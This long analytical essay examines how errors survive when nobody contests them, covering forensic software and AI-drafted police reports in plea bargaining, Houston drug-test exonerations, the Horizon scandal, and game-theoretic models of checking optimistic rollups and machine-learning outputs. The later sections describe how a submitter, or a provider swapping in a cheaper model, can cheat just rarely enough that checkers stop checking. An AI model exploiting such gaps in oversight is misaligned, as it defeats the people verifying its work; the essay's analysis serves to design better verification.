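Police can use face recognition to find a suspect and then leave it out of the case. One defender said that the software usually ranks possible matches to an image, an officer picks the most likely one, and a detective shows a witness that person's photograph among six. If the witness chooses it, police make an arrest. The prosecution then relies on the witness and describes the software as an investigative lead. Defence lawyers can ask for a hearing on whether evidence is reliable enough to use at trial, but the hearing won't cover the match, because the prosecution isn't using it at trial. They can still object to how police showed the photographs. But because the software picks out people who look like the culprit, it is likely to lead witnesses into honest mistakes, even when police show the photographs fairly. One defender had asked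 judges to extend reliability hearings to investigative leads, and most had refused.

All the defenders said they needed experts, and many had trouble getting them. People who understand the software tend to work for the companies that sell it or the government laboratories that use it. The few independent experts have too much work, and in one defender's area they had to wait until the end of a case for the court to pay them. Some lawyers never look for an expert because they assume a case is lost once they see it involves DNA, and they advise a plea. Even a sound objection does not always persuade a judge or jury. Interviewees thought that many people regard a machine as objective and take a figure like 800 octillion to mean certainty.

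### Evidence withdrawn under challenge

Some defenders overcame these obstacles and came close to a real examination of the software, such as when a court granted them access or agreed to hear their challenge. Five interviewees said that the prosecution or the company might then withdraw the evidence, or the prosecutor might offer a better plea deal.

For the client, this was often an excellent result, and a defence lawyer has a duty to take it. In the earlier formula, a better offer means a smaller *s*, so a defendant who was about to object may now do better by accepting. But if the defendant accepts, nobody rules on whether the software works. Six interviewees had mixed feelings about these outcomes, and some said the abandoned challenge would have taught them things they could use for later clients.

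Suppose a DNA program gives a misleading result in 20 of 1,000 cases, and defense lawyers win the right to examine it in ten of those 20. If the prosecution responds each time by dropping the evidence or offering a better plea deal, those ten defendants benefit, but no court rules against the program. The record of rulings against it is the same as if it had never made a mistake, so a later judge who asks whether any court has found it unreliable will correctly be told no.

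A defendant usually has one case to worry about, while a prosecutor's office may rely on the same program in hundreds more, and the company wants to keep selling it. It can make sense for them to give up one conviction, or part of a sentence, to avoid a damaging ruling. This is an inference, since Jin and Salehi did not interview prosecutors or companies, who may have had more ordinary reasons, such as saving the time of a hearing or having enough other evidence. So a withdrawal doesn't prove that the software was wrong. Whatever the motive, the cases that reach a ruling are likely to be those in which the prosecution was most confident of its software, so a run of favourable rulings is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks.

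The objection rate would miss this problem too. In these cases the objector did object, and still no judge examined the claim.

### Police reports drafted by AI

Police reports matter even more than forensic software, because nearly every case has one. In a minor case, the report may be almost all the information the prosecutor and the defence lawyer have. Some police departments now use language models to write the first drafts of these reports.

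The best-documented product is Draft One, made by Axon, which also sells Tasers and many of the body cameras police wear. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the steps. When an officer stops recording, the camera's audio uploads automatically and software transcribes it. Five minutes later the officer can ask for a draft. The officer selects the recording, enters the type of incident, the seriousness of the charge and whether there was an arrest, and chooses a length of about 200 to 800 words. The software suggests adding details that seem to be missing from the transcript, and the officer can type or dictate them. It then writes the narrative, leaving bracketed gaps where information is missing. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that it matches their recollection, and submits it or pastes it into the department's own system.

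EFF, a digital rights organisation that investigated Draft One in 2025, found that the software used only the words on the recording, not the images. Axon therefore advises officers to describe aloud what they see and do, repeat what other people say, and translate any foreign language, since the software will rely on their translation. This makes the officer's version of events prominent in the transcript before the model drafts the report. In the case of the eight packets, if the officer said "52 grams" at the scene, the draft would probably include that figure. It would not include the eight separate weights unless the officer had read them out or added them later.

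A defence lawyer would want to know which sentences the officer wrote, and whether the officer corrected any mistakes. In 2025 EFF found that this was often impossible to determine. Draft One did not save its first draft, which disappeared once the officer copied the text and closed the window. An Axon product manager said that this was by design, because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". The logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft had said. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, could not list the reports written with the tool. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from about four months, but only because it required officers to mention Draft One in the text, which made the reports searchable.

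Departments can probably now keep the first draft, since the contents page of Axon's May 2026 guide lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report". But according to the guide, the system does not store what an officer types or dictates before the draft is written, although the log records that the officer added something. In 2025, Axon was already comparing drafts with submitted reports, as a defence lawyer would want to do. *Edit Analysis for Draft One* (2025) told police departments that the company was using a language model for this, to learn what officers changed and improve the product. The results went to Axon as summaries with personal details removed, which would be of little use to a defendant.

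Readers are unlikely to notice that AI drafted a report unless it is labelled. ACLU of Oregon describes a study in which 92 senior officers, with an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, read 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with the AI tool Draft One. The officers did no better than a coin toss at identifying the AI-drafted ones. A *Mother Jones* investigation, discussed in Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025), reported that many departments trying the tool were not disclosing its use, which could leave prosecutors as well as defence lawyers unaware of it.

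The legal scholar Andrew Guthrie Ferguson has written the most thorough critique of AI-written police reports. Fan's (2025) review, *AI-Generated Police Reports*, highlights his argument that authorship matters in itself, because an officer who writes the first draft takes responsibility for it in a way that an editor may not. Ferguson is especially concerned about misdemeanours and minor felonies, where police do little further investigation. Plea bargaining makes this worse because, as Kiowa County Press' *Concerns about AI-written police reports spur states to regulate emerging practice* puts it, "there may never be a chance to check" whether the report matches what happened. The police report may already have influenced the charge and the decision to hold the defendant in jail.

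Axon answers that a human officer has to review and approve every report, as Police Magazine reported when the product came out. The company also offers two optional safeguards against careless approval. A department can have the software insert obvious errors that the officer must remove, or require a minimum amount of editing. An Axon director responded to the complaint about missing drafts by saying that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. EFF objects that a Draft One report has two authors, unlike a report an officer types in a word processor.

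EFF's argument is more convincing in that exchange, but Axon could make a stronger one than it did. A report based on body-camera audio comes with a recording, and anyone who doubts the report can play it. That is more than defendants had when officers wrote from memory. But it helps only if someone plays the recording, and a lawyer with hundreds of clients may not have time. The officer's review is no substitute, because the defendant often disputes the officer's account. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, were not satisfied with officer review either, and told police they would not accept narratives written with AI.

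California instead requires disclosure under SB 524, now section 13663 of the state's Penal Code. Every police agency must have a policy requiring reports written wholly or partly with AI to name each program used and state prominently that AI was involved. The officer must sign to confirm that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage the software drew on. These rules address two problems that Jin and Salehi's interviewees described, since a lawyer can see that software was used and the draft still exists.

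These provisions don't require anyone to compare the draft with the recording or the final report, and section 13663 doesn't require prosecutors to give the draft to the defence before a plea. Whether they must do so depends on the ordinary discovery rules. The section also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, which may make it harder to use a discrepancy against the officer in court. A defence lawyer in California can now learn from the report that an earlier draft exists, but has to ask for it before the client accepts an offer.

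## How many errors go uncontested

Courts don't count the mistakes in records that nobody contested. To count them, someone would have to recheck the evidence after the defendant has pleaded guilty, when the prosecutor, defence lawyer and judge have moved on to other cases. A crime laboratory in Houston did this for drug cases, because the manager of its drug section thought the laboratory should test everything it received.

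### Drug tests in Houston

Police use field test kits that cost about $2 each to decide at the roadside whether a substance is an illegal drug. The kind they used on the crumb in Amy Albritton's car contains cobalt thiocyanate. ProPublica reports that this chemical turns blue with cocaine and with more than 80 other compounds, including methadone, some acne medicines and several household cleaners. Other kits have three tubes, which the officer must break in the right order. Heat, cold or flashing police lights can spoil a reading. In Hillsborough County, Florida, sheriff's deputies recorded 15 false positives for methamphetamine in seven months of 2014 because they misunderstood which colours meant a positive result. Laboratories rarely tell officers about such mistakes, so officers have little reason to distrust the kits.

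The Houston police laboratory had no legal duty to test a substance once the defendant had pleaded guilty. According to the BBC, those samples had to wait behind the 50 or so cases a year that were still open and needed a result for court. But James Miller, who ran the drug section, had the chemists test them eventually. Houston police stepped up drug arrests after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, and by 2007 the laboratory was receiving 22,000 submissions a year. Some samples waited four years, and the chemists did not clear the backlog until 2015, according to Medill on the Hill's *Texas county highlights U.S. plea bargaining problem* (2016). Prosecutors routinely asked for permission to destroy the evidence in closed cases. In Albritton's case the prosecutor had already asked, and the crumb survived only because nobody had finished the paperwork.

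When the chemists found no drug, they emailed the district attorney's office. The office did not forward results in closed cases to the prosecutors who had handled them, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. In early 2014, Eric Dexheimer, a reporter at the Austin American-Statesman, noticed that Texas courts had reversed 21 drug convictions after late lab results. He asked the prosecutor Inger Chandler whether Harris County had more. She found hundreds of lab notices in an email inbox.

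Harold Monroe's case was among them. Houston police arrested him on 7 April 2014, after a field test indicated cocaine. He pleaded guilty on 10 April and received 90 days in jail. On 16 April the laboratory tested the substance and found no illegal drug. Possley (2017), who wrote up the case for the registry, says the report went unnoticed for many months. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals vacated the conviction on 7 December 2016, more than two and a half years after the test.

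Harold Peters pleaded guilty in the same county on 17 June 2014 and received a seven-month sentence. A different laboratory tested his sample and notified the prosecutors' conviction review unit directly on 25 June. The next day, Possley (2015) reports, the prosecution joined the defence in asking the court to vacate the conviction, and Peters went free. Both men had pleaded guilty before a test cleared them, but Peters got out quickly because his result reached somebody whose job was to act on it.

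### What the Houston figures count

By July 2016, the district attorney's audit of cases since 2004 had identified 298 people who pleaded guilty to drug possession although the laboratory found no drugs. Courts had overturned 131 of those convictions, according to a Houston Chronicle article reposted in smithforensic's *Unreliable 'field' drug tests* (2016).

ProPublica's figure of 212 comes from a shorter list, covering January 2004 to June 2015. That list contained 416 guilty pleas that a laboratory result had contradicted in some way. Subtracting the Houston police cases from the total gives the figures for the other police forces in the county:

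| Who made the arrest | Result contradicted the plea | No illegal drug found |
|---|---|---|
| Houston police | 301 | 212 |
| Other forces in Harris County | 115 | 39 |
| Total | 416 | 251 |

The difference between 251 and 298 probably comes from cases that prosecutors added later. ProPublica reported in the same month as the Chronicle that 119 no-drug convictions had been overturned and at least 172 still stood, for a total of at least 291. The district attorney later put the number at 317, according to Prison Legal News' *Texas leads nation in exonerations*.

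The laboratory found something wrong in all 301 cases, so the fraction 212 out of 301, about 70 per cent, shows only what kind of mistake it was. An error rate for field tests would also have to count the samples that turned out to be exactly what police had said. ProPublica published a similar calculation as an error rate for field tests in Las Vegas, then retracted it on learning that its sample was a collection of failed tests.

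The true rate in Houston may have been low. If only 5,000 of the laboratory's yearly submissions came from people who had pleaded guilty after a field test, there would have been 57,500 such cases over eleven and a half years, and 212 errors would be about 0.4 per cent of them. The 5,000 is a guess, used only to show how much the rate depends on this unknown number. In Florida, state laboratories found that 21 per cent of the evidence police had identified as methamphetamine was something else, and half of that was not an illegal drug. This suggests an error rate of around 10 per cent, but if police or lawyers were more likely to send doubtful samples to the laboratory, that figure overstates how often the kits are wrong.

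There is also some evidence that the Houston audit missed cases. After prosecutors there began requiring a laboratory report before a plea, dismissals rose by 31 per cent. ProPublica says this was mainly because the laboratory was clearing people.

The 165 contradicted pleas in which the laboratory did not rule out drugs are harder to classify. In some, the defendant had a different drug from the one on the record, or less of it. In others, there was too little left to analyse. The defendants may well have been guilty of something, but a wrong weight can be serious, as in the hypothetical case of the eight packets. According to the Innocence Project's *Why Are People Pleading Guilty to Crimes They Didn’t Commit?* (2015), the weight could decide whether the crime was a felony or a misdemeanour.

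Retesting also finds a false record only when the substance was misidentified. If an officer plants real cocaine on someone, the laboratory will confirm that it is cocaine. The National Registry of Exonerations' *Race and Wrongful Convictions* (2022) lists 259 people cleared of drug crimes that police had fabricated, and retesting would not have helped those whose planted drugs were real.

### Results that existed before the plea

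In 14 per cent of cases, the laboratory had cleared the defendant before the guilty plea, according to *Busted in Numbers* by Fathom, a design firm that analysed the Houston data with ProPublica. In the other 86 per cent, the results came weeks, months or years after the plea.

The 14 per cent is uncertain. Fathom does not say what total it is a percentage of, and another Fathom account of the project counts twenty people who pleaded guilty after a clean result, though some of these cases may be data errors. Twenty would be about 9 per cent of ProPublica's 212. The Chronicle, however, reported that all 298 pleas came before the tests. Fathom still thinks most of the twenty cases are real and that nobody had checked for a result. If so, those defendants could have ended their cases by having a lawyer ask for a report that already existed.

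### Do innocent people plead guilty?

L.J. Scott Jr., the chemist who developed the field test used in Harris County, defended it in an interview with ProPublica. He acknowledged that no field test is fail-safe and said he would have the results confirmed in a laboratory. But he thought guilty pleas offered some protection against mistakes. ABA Journal's *298 Texas drug suspects pleaded guilty* quotes him as saying that if a person is innocent, "he's probably not going to plead".

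The 298 convictions show that innocent people sometimes plead guilty. They don't quite refute Scott, who said "probably", because the list leaves out innocent people who refused a deal. If 1,000 had refused and these 298 had pleaded guilty, Scott would be right about most innocent defendants.

The laboratory's workload makes it unlikely that most innocent defendants refused a deal. It handled about 50 open drug cases a year that needed a result for court, or roughly 575 over the period of ProPublica's list. More than 212 of those, over a third, would have had to involve no illegal drug. This is possible, since innocent people have more reason to insist on a test, and prosecutors may have dropped some other cases without asking for one. But field tests would then have been wrong remarkably often among the defendants who contested them.

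Scott could also point to Chandler's view that many of these defendants had unknowingly bought fakes. But such a defendant knows no more than the officer about what the substance is, so a confession adds no evidence to the field test.

### Places where nobody checks

Harris County, which includes Houston, had 48 exonerations in 2016, out of 58 in all of Texas. Illinois, the next highest state, had 16, according to the Texas Tribune (2017). Harris County's count was more likely high because its laboratory looked for errors than because its courts were the worst in the country, so ranking places by known wrongful convictions would be misleading. Samuel Gross, a law professor who edited the study behind these figures, called the county "an unusual example of something you wouldn't otherwise see".

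In other places, according to the registry, the drugs almost always go untested if the defendant pleads guilty within days of arrest. A federal survey in 2013 found that 80 per cent of state and local drug laboratories left some of the cases they received untested. Of the laboratories that responded, 62 per cent named guilty pleas as one of the most common reasons, according to Medill on the Hill. Prosecutors in Portland, Oregon, reviewed old pleas and found five wrongful convictions, according to ProPublica's *Prosecutors in Portland change policy on drug convictions*, but they looked only at samples that the state's scientists had already analysed.

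The Quattrone Center for the Fair Administration of Justice, at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed the use of field tests across the United States and estimates that they play a part in about 773,000 drug arrests a year. Of the prosecutors who responded, 89 per cent said they allow guilty pleas without laboratory confirmation, and many laboratories said they do not test a sample once there has been a plea. These two findings are based on what officials say they do, the number of arrests is an extrapolation, and none of the three shows how often the kits are wrong. If 0.4 per cent of the 773,000 arrests involved no illegal drug, that would be about 3,100 arrests a year, and at 10 per cent it would be about 77,000. Laboratories could narrow this range by testing the samples they now leave untested after a plea.

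Outside drug cases, where a chemist can establish years later whether a powder was an illegal drug, the records are even less informative. Misdemeanour convictions in the United States outnumber felony convictions by at least four to one, but the registry found that misdemeanours made up fewer than 2 per cent of exonerations for crimes other than drug offences. The registry's explanation is that people with short sentences seldom try to clear their names, few organisations would help them if they did, and a quick plea leaves little evidence to reinvestigate. This is more likely than police making fewer mistakes over minor crimes.

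### The Post Office's accounts

Britain's Post Office relied for years on accounting software called Horizon. When Horizon showed more cash than a branch had in its till, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft or false accounting. Faults in the software had created some of these shortfalls, and in those cases no money was missing.

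Jo Hamilton, who ran a village post office in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021). Many of the others had pleaded guilty too. A sub-postmaster could be certain they had taken nothing and still be unable to explain the shortfall on the screen, because the Post Office and its supplier held the information needed to find a software fault.

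English law made their position harder. Until Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. Courts now presume that it was "unless there is evidence to the contrary", in the words of the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). A defendant therefore has to find some sign of a fault before the prosecution has to prove anything about the software. The presumption has a practical purpose, since few trials would go smoothly if prosecutors had to prove that every till and telephone exchange worked. But it means that courts accept records unless someone can object to them, and in the Horizon cases the people best placed to object could not see how the system worked.

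The Ministry of Justice published a call for evidence in January 2025 on whether the law should change, and took responses until 15 April. Computer Weekly reported that Richard Atkinson, president of the Law Society, which represents solicitors, said courts should not assume computers are flawless and called for regular review and disclosure of how systems perform. The *Probable Futures submission in response to call for evidence* argues that both section 69 and the presumption that followed it are out of date, because police now use AI to identify suspects and to write witness statements and crime reports. A public inquiry into Horizon published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. The presumption was still in force when Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* later called for urgent reform.

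Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of cases at over 900. This figure isn't directly comparable to Houston's 298, because a chemist had tested the evidence in each Houston case, whereas Parliament quashed hundreds of the Horizon convictions at once, by a 2024 law, without a court re-examining each one. Some of those defendants may really have taken money, but after so many years, and with accounts from unreliable software, it was no longer practical to find out which.

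The Horizon cases also show how uncontested errors can pile up. A wrong field test usually affects one person, but the same software fault can produce false shortfalls in many branches. If each sub-postmaster pleads guilty separately, the pleas don't confirm the software's figures, because none of the sub-postmasters had been able to check the software. To the prosecutor, though, the growing list of pleas seems to show that the figures are right.

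### How much can a judge learn from silence?

Suppose a share *e* of all claims is false. Objectors contest false claims at rate *a* and true claims at rate *b*. The false claims that nobody contests then make up *e*(1 − *a*) of the total, and the uncontested true claims make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*). The share of uncontested claims that are false is therefore

*e*(1 − *a*) / [*e*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *b*)]

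If 5 per cent of 10,000 claims are false, and objectors contest 10 per cent of the false claims and 1 per cent of the true ones, they contest 50 of the 500 false claims and 95 of the 9,500 true ones. That leaves 9,855 uncontested claims, of which 450, or 4.6 per cent, are false. A judge who learns that nobody objected to a claim should therefore lower the estimated chance that it is false only from 5 per cent to 4.6 per cent, even though false claims are ten times as likely to draw an objection.

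If objectors contest a share *a* of false claims and a share *b* of true ones, the odds that a claim is false are multiplied by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) when nobody objects. In this example that is 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The odds fall so little because 90 per cent of false claims go uncontested. To bring the share of errors among uncontested claims down from 5 per cent to 1 per cent without changing *b*, objectors would have to contest about 81 per cent of false claims. In Dervan and Edkins's cheating experiment, innocent students objected 44 per cent of the time and guilty ones 11 per cent. At those rates, if 5 per cent of all claims were false, 3.2 per cent of the uncontested ones would be.

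The formula needs *e* and *a*, and in an ordinary court nobody knows either. It is tempting to use the success rate of objections instead, because courts and companies can read it off their records. In the example, if the judge always rules correctly, 50 of the 145 objections succeed, or 34 per cent. But those same 145 objections and 50 successes could have come from very different sets of claims:

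| False claims among 10,000 | Share of false claims contested | Objections that succeed | Uncontested claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 34% | 0% |
| 500 | 10% | 34% | 4.6% |
| 2,000 | 2.5% | 34% | 19.8% |

The success rate covers only the claims that people chose to contest, and they don't choose at random. A court with no errors in its uncontested records would publish the same statistics as one in which a fifth of those records are wrong.

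A change in the success rate can also mislead. If objectors in the 5 per cent example became more careful and contested only 0.1 per cent of true claims, about 84 per cent of their objections would succeed, but the same 450 false claims would still stand. The higher rate would not mean that the records had become less reliable or that the system had become better at catching mistakes.

Similarly, the acquittal rate of about 13 per cent in federal trials doesn't show how many of the defendants who pleaded guilty were innocent. Those who went to trial may have had unusually good defences or unusually bad plea offers, and an acquittal means only that the prosecution failed to prove its case. To find out how many of the uncontested records are wrong, someone has to check some of them, as the chemists in Houston did.

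## Why checking stops when errors are rare

The chemists in Houston found errors because they kept testing samples after the cases had closed. Most overseers need a reason to do that kind of work. Defendants usually know whether they did what the record claims, so they can often tell that it is false without investigating. Someone overseeing an AI system lacks that knowledge and must spend time or money checking before finding anything to object to. If errors are rare, nearly all of those checks will find nothing.

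### Optimistic systems

Engineers call systems with a challenge period optimistic because these systems accept a posted result as correct unless someone proves it wrong in time. The best-known examples are optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from the Ethereum blockchain and post the results to it. The three leading ones, Arbitrum, Base and Optimism, secured over $30 billion in February 2025, according to *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025). Their challenge periods then lasted about seven days, because someone who posts a false result might try to keep challenges off the blockchain until time runs out. Ethereum's users generally believe that if someone did this, the community would step in and change the software within a week.

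In *opML*, the version for machine learning, a submitter runs a model and posts the answer, and a checker can rerun the model and challenge the result. The two sides find the step they disagree about by repeatedly halving the disputed computation, which takes about 40 halvings for a trillion steps. Settling a dispute therefore takes little computation, but a checker still has to rerun the whole model to find out whether the answer is wrong.

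Two correct runs of a model can give different answers because computers round numbers as they go. Even adding the same three numbers in a different order can change the total slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that optimistic systems rely on correct runs matching exactly. *opML* uses arithmetic that gives the same result on every machine but is slightly less accurate, while *TAO* (2025) accepts differences small enough for rounding to explain. Without some such rule, an honest checker could lose a deposit by objecting to an honest answer.

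In principle, one honest checker is enough to protect everyone, provided that checker actually looks for errors. *opML* calculates that if each of ten checkers is as likely to be corrupt as honest, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that at least one is honest.

### The checking game

*opML* describes the problem as a game between a submitter, who can cheat or be honest, and a checker, who can check or not. Running the model costs *C*, whether the submitter does it to produce an honest answer or the checker does it to test one. A checker who catches a cheat earns a reward *R*, and one who misses a cheat suffers a loss *L*. A submitter gains *B* by cheating successfully and loses a deposit *S* if caught. Each cell gives the checker's payoff first and then the submitter's:

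| | Submitter cheats | Submitter is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Checker checks | *R* − *C*, −*S* | −*C*, −*C* |
| Checker doesn't check | −*L*, *B* | 0, −*C* |

If the checker always checks, a submitter who cheats loses the deposit, so the submitter does better by being honest, as long as *S* is larger than *C*. But if the submitter is always honest, the checker gains nothing by paying *C* and does better by stopping. The submitter can then cheat and collect *B*. If the submitter always cheats, checking becomes worthwhile again, provided that *C* is less than *R* + *L*. So in every cell, one of them has a reason to change.

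The game does have a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts unpredictably, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain by changing. If the submitter cheats with probability *q*, a checker who checks gets *qR* − *C* on average, and one who doesn't gets −*qL*. The checker is willing to do either only when these are equal:

*qR* − *C* = −*qL*, so *q* = *C*/(*R* + *L*)

If *R* + *L* is 100, the cheating rate is 1 per cent when checking costs 1 and 20 per cent when it costs 20.

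A submitter who cheats just rarely enough to make checking not worthwhile may never be caught. Suppose checking a result costs 20, and catching a false one is worth 100 in rewards and avoided losses. If the submitter cheats 15 per cent of the time, each check brings the checker an average of 15, which is less than it costs. A checker who knows these odds therefore never checks, so nobody objects and 15 per cent of the results are false.

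Few people choose at random in this way, and real checkers seldom know how often others cheat. The equilibrium is more plausible as an average over many submitters and checkers who adjust to one another. It also leaves out people who check for other reasons. For example, a frequent user of a rollup may want to be sure their own transactions are safe, and some people check out of public spirit or to protect a reputation.

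### Why a harsher penalty may not reduce cheating

The deposit *S* does not appear in the formula for cheating. It affects how often the checker checks. If the checker checks with probability *v*, the submitter is indifferent between cheating and honesty when

−*vS* + (1 − *v*)*B* = −*C*, so *v* = (*B* + *C*)/(*B* + *S*)

Suppose that *R* + *L* is still 100, checking costs 1 and a successful cheat gains 100. With a deposit of 100, the checker checks about half of the results. With a deposit of 900, the checker checks only about a tenth. The cheating rate is 1 per cent in both cases, but the share of all results that are false and uncaught rises from about 0.5 per cent to 0.9 per cent. A larger deposit makes cheating riskier, so the checker checks less often, until cheating is as tempting as before.

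This result assumes that the reward stays the same when the penalty rises. Mamageishvili and Felten (2023), in *Incentive Schemes for Rollup Validators*, analyse a version in which the cheat's deposit pays for the reward. A larger deposit then does reduce cheating, because it gives the checker more to gain by looking. But it also reduces checking, so the checker catches a smaller share of the cheating that remains. In their model, a larger deposit makes successful cheating rarer only once it exceeds the square root of *UL*, where *U* is the amount a cheat could steal. In their example, *U* is $1 billion and *L* is $100,000, so the deposit must exceed $10 million, ten times the deposit they assume.

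### More checkers, less checking

Adding checkers might seem an obvious remedy. Mamageishvili and Felten find that in equilibrium it makes matters worse, because each checker can leave the work to the others and has to share any reward with them. They assume that a check costs $1:

| Number of checkers | Chance that each one checks | False claims per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.9 |
| 2 | 96.8% | 1.9 |
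| 6 | 68.3% | 4.1 |
| 12 | 43.7% | 5.3 |

The chance that nobody checks a given claim is about one in a thousand in every row. As checkers are added, each one checks less often, which offsets the larger number of checkers, while submitters cheat more often. With twelve checkers, a false claim is about six times as likely to get through as with one. The rates are tiny because a $1 check protects the checker from losing $100,000, and few overseers of AI have such a strong incentive. Mamageishvili and Felten recommend having as few checkers as possible, though more than one may be necessary in case some go offline.

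People who know that others are checking may check less themselves. *opML*'s figure of 99.9 per cent for ten checkers doesn't account for this, because *opML* treats honesty as a fixed trait, so that each new checker adds protection.

Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Games in Public Announcement*, study the same problem in a wider class of cases, including public tenders and PhD defences, where an announcement stands unless someone objects in time. They find that in some equilibria with two checkers, one free rides completely by never checking, while the other checks exactly as often as it would alone. This can happen when the reward for catching a cheat is large compared with what an idle checker loses if the other one catches the cheat.

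Even when fraud is certain, checking for it may be unprofitable. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, consider systems that reward only one successful challenger. If *N* checkers all find the fraud and are equally likely to win, the reward has to cover *N* times the cost of checking, plus the cost of pursuing one challenge. With a checking cost of 20 and a pursuit cost of 30, one checker needs a reward of at least 50, but ten need 230. The cheat can also recover part of the cheat's deposit by having an ally file a challenge. If the cheat controls the order in which challenges count, the ally can always come first. Lee and colleagues show that paying every successful challenger can solve these problems, as long as the deposit is large enough to cover everyone's costs and the cheat still loses a good part of it.

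Paying people for each check, whether or not they find anything, creates a different temptation, to skip the work and still get paid. In *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking the outputs of language models, a checker could approve an answer without running the model and rely on the other checkers to be right. Checkers must therefore provide evidence that they did the computation.

Landis (2023) proves in *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* that the usual rollup design is not incentive compatible, meaning that people pursuing their own interests won't reliably do what the designer intended. If checking were free, the checker would always know when to object and the submitter would always be honest, but any cost of checking makes that outcome unstable. The result holds even if checkers can object without looking first.

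### Can a right that people seldom use still deter?

Defenders of these systems can reply that a lack of objections may mean the system has deterred false claims. The checking game supports this argument in some conditions. In Mamageishvili and Felten's example with one checker, the checker examines 99.9 per cent of claims but almost never objects, because it finds a false one less than once in a million.

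This works only if the threat is credible. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) considers a company that has promised to run one AI model and is tempted to run a cheaper one. The company has no reason to cheat in a single transaction if the chance of an audit, multiplied by the deposit it would lose, is at least as large as the saving. If the cheaper model saves two cents per query and the company loses $20 when caught, checking one query in a thousand is enough. A larger penalty helps here because the system sets the audit rate in advance, so nobody responds by checking less. The calculation assumes an honest auditor and audits that are never wrong.

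Deterrence also requires that the cheat acts deliberately and believes the odds of being caught are high enough. That belief may be wrong in either direction. A bluff about checking can work for years if nobody tests it, but a cheat who gets away with one small false claim may try a larger one. Outsiders can't easily tell which situation a system is in. Lee (2025) points out in *Looking for Attention* that validators, the people who are supposed to check a rollup, do little that others can see while everything is going well, so a diligent validator looks much like one who merely keeps a computer switched on. For this reason, Lee and *opML* both propose surprise tests of checkers' attention.

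Challenges may also be rare for reasons that have nothing to do with the challenge period. Landis wrote in 2023 that the verifier's dilemma had not yet become a practical problem because rollups had not yet decentralised the job of processing transactions. An operator with a known identity has a reputation to lose whether or not anyone challenges its results. Arbitrum also explains that before it introduced its current dispute system, BoLD, only parties on an approved list could post or challenge claims about the results. The lack of challenges by outsiders in those years therefore isn't evidence that an open right to object was deterring anyone.

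### How often people dispute real claims

The best figures come from UMA, a system that settles questions about real-world events. Polymarket, a site where people bet on such events, uses it to decide who has won. Someone posts an answer with a deposit, and the answer becomes final if nobody disputes it within a period of two hours to two days. Holders of UMA's digital tokens vote on disputed answers.

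*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) puts the dispute rate at about 1.5 per cent of proposed answers. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 2,358 disputed markets on Polymarket, less than 1 per cent of those settled through UMA. UMA gives a rate of 2 per cent and says that more than 80 per cent of those disputes are about timing, usually because someone posted an answer too early. That leaves about 0.4 per cent of answers disputed as inaccurate.

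UMA presents these figures as proof that its method is reliable. It also states that voters agree on 99.6 per cent of the questions that reach a vote, but that number appears to be 100 per cent minus the 0.4 per cent of answers disputed for accuracy, which doesn't measure agreement among voters. A low dispute rate can't show how many of the undisputed answers are right, for the same reason that a low trial rate can't show how many guilty pleas are correct.

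Still, silence on UMA is probably better evidence than silence in most other systems. Anyone who has bet on an election has a strong reason to notice if the wrong candidate is declared the winner, and can usually check by reading the news. In the checking game's terms, *L* is large and *C* is close to zero. Someone who receives a long AI-written analysis is in the opposite position if checking it takes days and a mistake would mostly hurt other people.

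Base, a large rollup, no longer relies on challenges alone. It says that under its old system, withdrawals took at least seven days and someone had to challenge every false claim. If challengers could not afford to fund every dispute, a false result could become final. Each claim now comes with a proof from secure hardware that has rerun the transactions. Challengers have five days to dispute the claim, or one day if a cryptographic proof also supports it. Base doesn't report that a false claim ever got through the old system, so we can infer from the change that its engineers were worried about missed challenges, but not how often challenges failed.

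### Honest mistakes

A penalty may make people more careful, but it can't deter an error they don't know they are making. An officer who writes 52 grams instead of 48 by mistake isn't weighing the gain from cheating against the chance of getting caught. Raising the penalty for a wrong result also doesn't change how often the chemical in a field drug test turns blue.

UMA's own AI system, the Optimistic Truth Bot, is an example. It drafts answers to UMA's questions, and people have 48 hours to find fault with them, according to Morgan's *UMA Trains GPT To Admit Doubt*. Morgan's later report, *UMA's Truth Bot Joins Polymarket, Accuracy Hits 95%*, gives the bot's accuracy in the headline. At that rate, one answer in 20 is wrong. If people disputed the bot's answers only as often as UMA's answers in general, about 2 per cent of the time, at least three-fifths of its mistakes would stand, even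 if every dispute were justified. People may well check the bot more closely than that, but the threat of a dispute won't give it more information about the world.

Unlike the cheating rate in the game, the rate of honest mistakes does not adjust to how often people check. But checking is still worthwhile only if the error rate is above *C*/(*R* + *L*). Suppose that *R* + *L* is 100, *C* is 1, and a check always finds any error. If an AI system is wrong 5 per cent of the time, checking an answer is worth 5 on average, so the checker checks everything and catches every mistake. If a better version is wrong only 0.5 per cent of the time, a check is worth only 0.5, which is less than *C*. The checker stops and all of its errors stand, so the more accurate system leaves more errors in the record than the less accurate one did.

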